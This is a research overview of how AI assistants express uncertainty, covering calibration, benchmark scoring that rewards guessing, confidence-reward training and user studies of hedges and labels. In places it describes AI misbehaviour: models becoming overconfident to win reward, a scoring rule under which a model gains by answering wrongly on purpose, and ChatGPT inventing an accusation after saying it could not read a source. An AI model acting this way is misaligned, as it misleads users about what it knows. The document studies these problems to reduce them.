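The second row of the table shows that a model's stated confidence can leave out information contained in its token probabilities. After ordinary training, the model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the figures it would have got by stating 100% confidence every time. The stated confidence therefore gave no evidence about which answers were wrong, but the token probabilities for the same answers did, with an AUROC of 0.72.

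Post-training is part of the explanation. Pretraining favours calibration because a model scores better when the probability it gives each possible continuation is close to how often that continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, instead trains the model to produce outputs that the developer rewards. OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

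"Ordinary training" in the table means reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a mistake. The reward doesn't depend on how the model expresses doubt, so it gives the model no incentive to express doubt accurately. On the six other tests, this training left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 54%, while the ECE of the stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

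The way people rate answers may be another cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this process rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. For example, a rater who cannot check a birthday may find a definite date more helpful than "I'm not sure". If the reward model learns to score definite wording even slightly higher, the language model can raise its score on every answer by using it.

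The evidence for this cause is less direct. Damani and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2025 in which models that began well calibrated became overconfident after reinforcement learning. A bias among raters could explain this, but so could right-or-wrong rewards. WildBench, a test in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, provides a more specific example. Kalai and colleagues read its grading instructions and concluded that "I don't know" might score lower than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination. Their conclusion is based on the instructions rather than actual scores, so it shows an incentive but not the size of its effect.

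### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues mostly blame benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They examined ten influential ones, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. On a right-or-wrong test, the second model scores higher, 64 to 60, even though it made 36 false statements and the first made none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This still holds for models with web search, because guessing can still raise the score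 when the search finds nothing useful.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same fault in four older benchmarks and adds a distinction between multiple-choice and open questions. A random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. The paper also notes that changing a benchmark's scoring affects training directly only if developers train on the benchmark. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has been used for both training and testing. Otherwise, new scoring can affect training only indirectly, through developers' wish to do well on the test.

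Kalai and colleagues argue that adding specialised hallucination tests would not be enough, because right-or-wrong tests would still outnumber them. They want mainstream benchmarks to state a confidence target, *t*, in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This penalty comes from rearranging the formula for the answering threshold in the previous section, so a target of 90% means a penalty of 9 points.

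A stated target also makes the model's behaviour easier to check. Testers can ask the same questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that responds properly will abstain more often as the target rises, and the answers it does give should be right more often than the target requires. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it without asking the model to put a number on its confidence or having to interpret the many ways of expressing doubt. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used similar penalties for wrong answers.

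### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead of the test. In their method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that forecasters use to grade probabilities.

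To see why this encourages accurate confidence, suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right. The average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The average score is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

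With some penalties, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose than by making an honest attempt. This can happen with the logarithmic score, a common alternative whose penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose.

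On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy barely changed, at 62.1% instead of 63.0%. In a separate experiment with 15,000 maths problems, the ECE on maths tests fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On the six other tests, the model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large for a product to show the model's stated confidence and expect users to take it literally.

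Much of the gain on HotpotQA came from learning how often the model was right overall. Its average Brier penalty fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that stated 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.24. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned, to some extent, to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR also made it less likely to give high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

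Damani and colleagues also trained one version of the model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty before training it on maths. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell significantly, possibly because the extra training overwrote some of the model's knowledge. All these results come from one small model, so the size of the gain may differ in the much larger models used in commercial assistants.

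RLCR also trains the model to state a number, while assistants mostly express doubt in words. Kalai and colleagues give "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" as an example of how unnatural exact probabilities can sound. To match the wording to the model's confidence, which researchers call linguistic calibration, a developer could estimate the chance of being right from repeated answers, decide that "probably" should cover chances between 70% and 90%, and reward the model for using the word in that range. The wording would be only as reliable as the estimate. If the estimate came from agreement among answers, the training would teach the model to state its consistent mistakes without hedging.

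### How current models do when wrong answers cost points

Some tests now separate abstentions from errors. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks models about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. A right-or-wrong test would have scored them equally, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained much more often. Two models from 2025, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, abstained too often, each declining about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models that decline also tell users where to find reliable information.

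The most closely watched test of this kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions with the help of an automated system, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no access to search. The score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

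Abstentions and partly right answers count as 0. In the terms of the previous section, *k* is 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above 0, the score a model would get for declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, was right more often than Claude but scored about −10 because it rarely abstained. Scores have risen sharply since then. The table combines the launch results with a September report from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the company's current results in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some figures are calculated from the published ones.

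| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1, latest | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The last row therefore understates the improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score and answers about 12 in 100 questions incorrectly.

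Most of the improvement has come from greater knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus gave wrong answers to about half of the questions it did not get right, and abstained or gave partly right answers to the rest. For Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model, the share of wrong answers was about 57%, on a harder set of questions.

Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 91% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 91% of all its answers were false. Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of 4% on version 1.1, the lowest of any models. The questions have changed since the Gemini 3 Flash result, but a gap that large suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing when they try.

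A low rate alone does not make a model useful. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on version 1.1 with 8%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong and abstains on nine, its rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it then answers one of those nine correctly, its rate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%, even though it made no new errors.

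The net score avoids that problem but depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a cautious model gets 60% of questions right and 2% wrong. It would score 58, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 67. If the penalty were three points per wrong answer instead of one, the cautious model would lead by 54 to 43. A company choosing a model for medical questions might reasonably prefer the cautious one, even though it answers fewer questions.

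Artificial Analysis has also taken a step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed. Its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now includes the test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate for 5%, so abstaining can now improve a model's place in a general ranking. Oddly, in the example with 79 right answers, turning one abstention into a right answer would lower the model's total from 10.04 points to 10.00, because the rise in the hallucination rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

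These scores also come from favourable conditions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the instruction given before each question, which tells the model to be clear if it does not know, because this is better than a wrong answer. The test therefore measures how well a model abstains when asked to. Few users write such an instruction, and an assistant may guess more often without one in its system prompt.

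## What forms does disclosure of uncertainty take?

A product can disclose uncertainty through a word, a number, a colour, a link, a question or a refusal. Only some of these forms depend on a confidence signal. A medical question from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which tested chatbot designs on American adults, helps to compare them. It asked for the recommended oral dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The researchers wrote a right answer and a wrong one. In the right answer, treatment typically starts at 100 mg twice a day and continues at 200 to 400 mg twice a day. The wrong one makes each dose five times as large, starting at 500 mg and continuing at 1,000 to 2,000 mg. Both have the same tone and end with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional, so a reader who doesn't know the drug can't tell which is right.

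### Standing notices

ChatGPT has for years shown a warning near its text box that it can make mistakes. Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had similar warnings in 2025. Users learn from such a warning that errors happen, but not how often, on which subjects, or whether the answer they are reading contains one. Its main strength is that it appears even when the model can't detect its own error, for example when it has learned the wrong dose of a drug.

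OpenAI's help page on whether ChatGPT tells the truth lists invented quotations, studies and citations among the possible errors, and advises people to use ChatGPT as a first draft and not as a final source.

A medical disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor", is similar to a standing notice, except that the model writes it, so a new model may omit it. In *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to successive generations of language models. They also gave 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images to models that accept images. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

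The researchers counted only statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling someone to see a doctor did not count, so neither labetalol answer would have qualified. The results therefore show that chatbots mostly stopped describing their own limits, but not that they stopped referring people to doctors.

A disclaimer rate of 1% is very low. If a model made five errors in 100 answers and attached a disclaimer to one answer, at least four errors would have none. Fewer disclaimers might be reasonable if the answers had become reliable enough, and Sharma and colleagues found that models which read the images more accurately gave fewer of them. They want disclaimers that adapt to the clinical context of each answer, which would make them more like hedges.

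### Walters v. OpenAI

Notices can also protect the developer. In May 2025, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case about an accusation ChatGPT made up. Two years earlier, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint by a gun-rights group. When he pasted in text from the complaint, the summary was accurate. When he supplied a link, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. It then produced a summary falsely stating that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money.

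The judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as a statement of fact. OpenAI had warned users repeatedly, including in its terms of use, that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, and Riehl knew from experience that it invented things. The judge also relied on warnings in the conversation itself, one of which was that the complaint dated from after ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, a period it had no information about. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

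The judge's other reasons were that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, partly because it had warned users extensively, and that he could not recover damages.

The ruling gives developers a reason to keep their notices, but it doesn't establish that a warning will always protect them. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision, and Riehl was an experienced user who had received several specific warnings and did not believe the answer. A patient who took 500 mg of labetalol on a chatbot's advice would have suffered a different kind of harm and would bring a different kind of claim. The case also shows a weakness of warnings within a conversation, since ChatGPT correctly gave two reasons why it could not summarise the document and then summarised it anyway.

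### Hedges

A hedge is part of the answer, so it can change with the answer. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes sample phrases that identify the reason for doubt, such as "If my calculations are correct" and "If my sources are correct". These can help more than a plain "I think", which only weakens the claim. When a model gives a dose of labetalol, for example, "If my sources are correct" also shows the reader what to check.

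When a model answers a question about a medicine with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure", it attributes the uncertainty to itself, and a pharmacist may be able to answer. An impersonal hedge, such as "It is unclear whether", attributes the uncertainty to the evidence, so the pharmacist may be unsure too.

Warren and colleagues' test materials show how an impersonal hedge can mislead. One question asked for the acceleration of a block pushed across a frictionless surface. In the low-confidence version of the answer, the chatbot added that there might be disagreement "in the math world", but there is none, because acceleration is force divided by mass. In the low-confidence labetalol answer, it added that "not all the sources I checked agree". If a product added that sentence because the model had given the token "500" a low probability, the product would be inventing a disagreement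 between sources, and perhaps the sources too.

### Labels and percentages

Labels and percentages show uncertainty in the interface rather than in the wording of the answer. Warren and colleagues displayed a confidence rating under each answer, either as a label ("high" or "low") or as a percentage (85% or 30%). They assigned these ratings for the experiment, so an answer that gave the wrong dose could appear with high confidence. A real product would have to calculate the rating from a confidence signal.

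A high/low label doesn't show the threshold between the two. If a system estimates that the labetalol answer has a 70% chance of being right, a product with a 50% threshold would label it "high" and one with a 90% threshold would label it "low". A percentage avoids this problem, but readers may disagree about what it measures.

When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. If someone takes "85%" to mean that the system has already checked a labetalol dose, the figure gives them no reason to check it themselves, even though an 85% probability would.

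### Highlighted words and claims

Highlighting shows which part of an answer is doubtful. One interviewee suggested putting the less certain parts in bold and asking the reader to check them. In the incorrect answer about labetalol, the highlighting should mark the doses but not the advice to consult a professional.

The simplest system would highlight words with low token probabilities. But the model may give "typically" a low probability because "usually" would fit just as well, so the highlight could reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the facts. Marking whole claims avoids some of these misleading highlights. The system first has to divide the answer into separate statements, such as a drug's starting dose and its maximum dose, and then estimate the chance that each is right. This takes more computation and adds another step that can go wrong.

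In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues developed eight visual conventions for marking uncertainty in summaries, mainly for intelligence analysts. They also proposed a checking system with three virtual agents. One of its four prototypes is an interactive simulation, and the other three are videos showing how the system would work.

Highlighting can't mark information the answer leaves out. People with asthma generally should not take labetalol, but neither test answer mentions this. A reader with asthma could see the correct dose without any highlights and conclude nothing was wrong.

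### Source links and checking tools

A source link lets readers judge the answer for themselves. OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT's search and deep research tools provide cited answers, and suggests looking for citations as one way to tell whether search is on. If an answer about a labetalol dose has no links, the dose may have come from the model's training alone.

A link shows only that the product has pointed to a page, and that page might give the dose for an injection instead of a tablet. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed chatbot links to websites that didn't exist. Others said they might not open a link when in a hurry. Interviewees liked designs that quoted the relevant passage beside the claim, because this made checking easier and showed what had come from the source. For labetalol, a quoted sentence with the starting dose would be much quicker to check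 than a link to a long page about the drug.

In September 2023, Google added a tool to its chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini) that helps users check its answers. When the user presses a button, the tool compares statements in the answer with Google Search results. It highlights a statement in green if it finds similar content, and in orange if it finds different content or nothing relevant. A statement with no highlight isn't necessarily right, because the tool may not have had enough information to assess it.

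The tool would probably mark the 500 mg dose in orange, since reliable pages give 100 mg. It checks the answer against the web, not the model's own confidence, so it can catch a mistake that the model makes every time. It is less useful when the web contains the same mistake. In early 2026, it could have marked the old £85,000 deposit limit in green because so many pages still gave that figure.

### Clarifying questions and abstention

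Sometimes the model lacks information about the user's situation. In one example in the 2025 Spec, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of telling the user that the label is hard to read and asking for the drug's name. It rejects both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen.

A model asked for a labetalol dose could first ask whether the user has asthma or takes other medicines. This shows the user that the right advice depends on the answer. It doesn't show whether the model knows the dose, and sensible questions could make a wrong dose seem more trustworthy.

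Clarifying questions take up the user's time. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to assume the city in New York, answer, and mention that there are other Rochesters. When a user asks for the roster of the Giants, a name shared by at least three teams, the model may ask which one. A wrong assumption about a medical dose could do far more harm than an extra question.

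A model that abstains when asked for a drug dose avoids giving a wrong one, but the user may not know why it abstained. "I can't help with that" might mean that the model lacks the information, that a rule forbids an answer, or that the operator has restricted the subject. A reply is clearer and more useful if it explains that the model can't give a reliable dose and suggests checking the leaflet or asking a pharmacist.

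A model's statement that it is unsure does not always reflect what it knows. In an example in the 2025 Spec, an operator tells the model to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The Spec also sometimes allows a model to answer as if it did not know something dangerous or confidential. Such cases should be rare in ordinary use.

### What the main products use

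The table covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, a search-based assistant. It gives the years when each description applied because companies often change their interfaces.

| Form | Use in the five products | Research designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing notice | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot (2025) | |
| Hedge, clarifying question or abstention | All five can produce these in their answers | Warren and colleagues tested hedges combined with source icons |
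| Source links | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (2026); Copilot and Perplexity (2025) | Warren and colleagues tried pop-ups and dropdowns with excerpts |
| Comparison with search results | Gemini (introduced in 2023) | |
| High/low label or percentage | Not a standard part of answers in any of the five (2025) | Warren and colleagues tested both |
| Marked uncertain passages | Not a standard part of answers in any of the five, apart from Gemini's search check (2025) | Armstrong and colleagues built prototypes |

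The products have mostly disclosed uncertainty in ways that don't require developers to estimate the chance that an answer is right, such as standing notices and search results. Poor calibration is one likely reason percentages have not become standard. Users can still ask an assistant for a percentage, but the verbalised confidence they get may be unreliable.

### Developers' rules on wording

OpenAI's 2025 Spec asks the model to hedge in natural, conversational language and not to give percentages unless a user or operator requests them. In an answer about the drug labetalol, for example, the model should write "I believe" rather than "I am 70% confident". The Spec also lists causes of uncertainty, including gaps in knowledge, outdated information, unclear requests and questions that nobody can answer definitively.

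The section on expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec. The context of a conversation can implicitly override a guideline. The rule against lying, which also covers lying about the model's confidence, is stronger, and only an explicit instruction can override it. If an operator wants brief answers, the model might therefore shorten its hedges, but it should not give a false impression of certainty. In one example, the operator asks for only JavaScript code. The approved answer uses a code comment to state its assumption about where the code will run, which keeps to the required format.

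OpenAI's release notes give only the title of the section added in August 2026, "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The same update removed guidance that OpenAI considered outdated because it predated reasoning models.

According to Newsroom America, the October rewrite replaced most of the style rules with a general aim of adapting to what people prefer. This could conflict with honesty if a user prefers confident answers. A dose stated without hedging, for example, may please the user but overstate what the model knows. Mowshowitz notes that guidelines in the new version are still weak defaults that context can override.

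In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model in general terms to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and to avoid deliberately vague answers and needless caveats. Under these rules, Claude should not express more confidence in a labetalol dose than it has, or add needless warnings to a well-established dose.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules with the constitution's emphasis on character. The difference affects how outsiders can check the models. A tester can compare one reply with OpenAI's pill-bottle example, but needs many answers to find out whether Claude's confidence is calibrated.

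### Choices that affect every form

A product can show a confidence rating for a whole answer or for each claim in it. Suppose an answer about labetalol gives a starting dose, a maintenance dose and a maximum dose, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%. Both figures are correct, so the product has to make clear which one it is showing.

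A single rating can also hide which claim is doubtful. If the first two doses each have a 99% chance of being right and the maximum has a 50% chance, the chance that all three are right is about 49%. A "low confidence" label would cast doubt on a starting dose that is almost certainly right. Rating each claim would show the reader that the maximum is the doubtful one, but would also clutter the answer.

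Numbers are more precise than words, but they can suggest more precision than the system has. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels. One participant wanted a percentage for a drug question but accepted "high confidence" for a simple one. He also wanted the figure for his own health to be 100%, which no system could honestly provide. Words fit more naturally into a conversation, but people disagree about how much confidence a phrase like "very confident" expresses.

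Designers must also choose whether to show the warning automatically or only on request. A dropdown keeps the answer short, but the reader has to open it. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 947 sometimes checked answers, 39 never did and 14 always did. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking. Many readers, including those who see no reason to doubt the answer, would therefore miss a rating shown only on request.

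Designers could decide what uncertainty to show automatically based partly on how important the subject is. In the survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-play and games. A product could, for example, automatically show uncertainty about a labetalol dose but put uncertainty about a recipe in a dropdown.

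Finally, a product can explain what its confidence rating is based on. Warren and colleagues tried two designs, a pop-up explaining that the rating reflected the quality of the sources and a dropdown listing the sources within the chat. Interviewees wanted such explanations, but they have to match the method used to produce the rating. For example, a system that samples repeated answers could accurately report that "eight of ten answers gave the same dose." This would show readers that the system had measured the model's consistency but had not checked the dose against a medical source.

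## Do signs of uncertainty help people decide when to rely on an answer?

A signal of doubt is useful if it lowers people's acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones. Lower acceptance alone is not enough, because a warning that makes people distrust everything also leads them to reject right answers. In the invented figures below, two signals lower overall acceptance by the same amount, but only one helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

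| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | All answers accepted, if half are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No signal | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 80% |
| Signal that causes a general fall | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 60% |
| Useful signal | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |

Researchers who measured only overall acceptance would find no difference between the two signals.

Even the useful signal leads users to reject some right answers. Suppose an assistant is right 90 times in 100. Without a signal, its users accept 81 right answers and seven wrong ones. With the useful signal, they accept 72 right answers and four wrong ones, so they lose nine right answers to avoid three wrong ones. If each accepted right answer adds one point and a rejected answer adds nothing, the signal helps only when each accepted wrong answer subtracts more than three points. The benefit therefore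 depends on how often the assistant is wrong, and most experiments on this question used systems that were wrong at least half the time.

### How well people judge unmarked answers

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Readers overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Adjusting the explanations to reflect the model's confidence brought readers' confidence closer to the model's and made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

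A long answer can unintentionally signal confidence. A developer who adds "I'm not sure" to a long, detailed answer may be working against the confident impression the detail creates.

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American adults each looked at a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot and rated how accurate the answer seemed, from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The wrong answers included watering a snake plant every day and the fivefold overdose of labetalol. The small difference in ratings leaves a lot of room for a good signal of uncertainty to help.

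### Hedges when people can check

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, choosing four that were right and four that were wrong. Participants could also open the linked sources, search the web or use anything else they liked.

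One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems"). A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
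| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, however, so the evidence for an advantage of first-person hedges is suggestive at best. Any advantage may come from how people interpreted the hedge. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's own limits, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

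The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Accuracy could still rise because the hedges led people to use other sources, and almost any other source was likely to be better than an AI that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, participants said they had relied on the AI for 57.4% of hedged answers and 73.2% of unhedged ones, and had used their own web search for 34.1% and 23.0%.

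Kim and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right. In the first-person group, acceptance of right answers fell from 92.2% without a hedge to 89.2% with one, and acceptance of wrong answers fell from 56.4% to 48.0%. In the impersonal group, acceptance fell from 94.8% to 83.1% for right answers and from 67.2% to 52.0% for wrong ones. Both hedges were useful signals, but only narrowly, because acceptance fell more for wrong answers than for right ones by just 5.4 percentage points in the first-person group and 3.5 in the impersonal group. People still accepted about half of the wrong answers that carried a hedge.

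The result would probably be different with a better assistant. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right half the time, hedging an answer at random raises accuracy by (8.4 − 3.0)/2, or 2.7 points. If it is right 90% of the time and people react in the same way, the gain is 0.84 points and the loss 2.7, so accuracy falls by about 1.9 points. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 74% of the time. These figures are rough because they rest on small differences in an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that random hedges help only when the assistant is fairly poor. A good assistant has to hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong.

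### Hedges when people cannot check

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much this targeting matters. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the AI model GPT-4.1 tries to find it, places its choice and reports back. The person cannot see the pieces the model is choosing from. A description such as "the pink piece" may fit several of them, and in these recordings the model picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

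The researchers showed each of 210 people in the UK one of five versions of these exchanges. Participants chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask the model to explain it, or give a more specific instruction.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
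| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message, participants accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often. The model often repeated the person's own vague words, which didn't show which piece it had picked. A precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without any hedge, because people could compare it with the instruction. This form of disclosure does not require the model to detect its own error.

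Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves helped further, and participants then judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to place the hedges, which no real product could do.

The fourth version is closer to what a product could do. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge whenever the probabilities were spread widely enough across the pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points and of wrong moves by only 6.9. The differences were not statistically significant, but a useful signal would have lowered acceptance of wrong moves more.

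When the method failed to hedge a wrong move, people accepted it 62% of the time, compared with 56% among people who saw only descriptions. The rise is small and may be chance, but people who have seen some hedges might reasonably take the absence of one as a sign that the model is sure. On right moves that the method hedged by mistake, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

Random hedges helped somewhat in the medical experiment, where participants could look up the answer. Nearly random hedges did not help in the puzzle, where participants had only the conversation to go on. A misplaced hedge gave them a reason to reject a good move, and they had no way to find out that it was good.

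### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether a more detailed signal is more helpful, since it shows people where to look. They recruited 192 Americans with a university education and experience of language models, and divided them into four equal groups. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. They could follow the AI's links or use a search panel beside its answer.

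One group saw no scores. A second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with the main claim linked to points for and against it and a score on each. A fourth saw answers in which less probable words had a darker red background.

The displays changed people's behaviour but did not improve accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the groups with no significant differences.

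Marking individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The rise was about the same for right answers (82.7% to 88.6%) as for wrong ones (51.7% to 57.3%), though a table in the same paper gives slightly different figures, with acceptance of wrong answers starting at 47.2%. People accepted more answers of both kinds, whereas in the invented example they accepted fewer of both. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people. If a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look safe by comparison, although the colour reflects the model's choice of wording as much as the facts. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

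The diagram made participants less likely to check other sources. Those who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI, but they did not agree with it more, and they were less confident in their own answers. One participant said the tool had already summarised the key information. The diagram could not provide independent evidence because it came from the same model as the answer, and a model that has learned a false fact can also produce a neat set of arguments for it.

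These participants searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%), as a designer would want. The extra searching did not make their final answers more accurate, so noticing that an answer may be wrong and finding the right one seem to be separate problems.

The single bar for the whole answer did no better. Participants accepted 76.6% of right answers, about six points lower than without scores, and 55.1% of wrong answers, about three points higher. These differences could easily be due to chance. The bar showed the model's stated confidence, which the researchers left uncorrected because users of current products would get the same overconfident figures. Some participants noticed that this confidence did not always match the quality of the answers, which made them less willing to rely fully on the scores.

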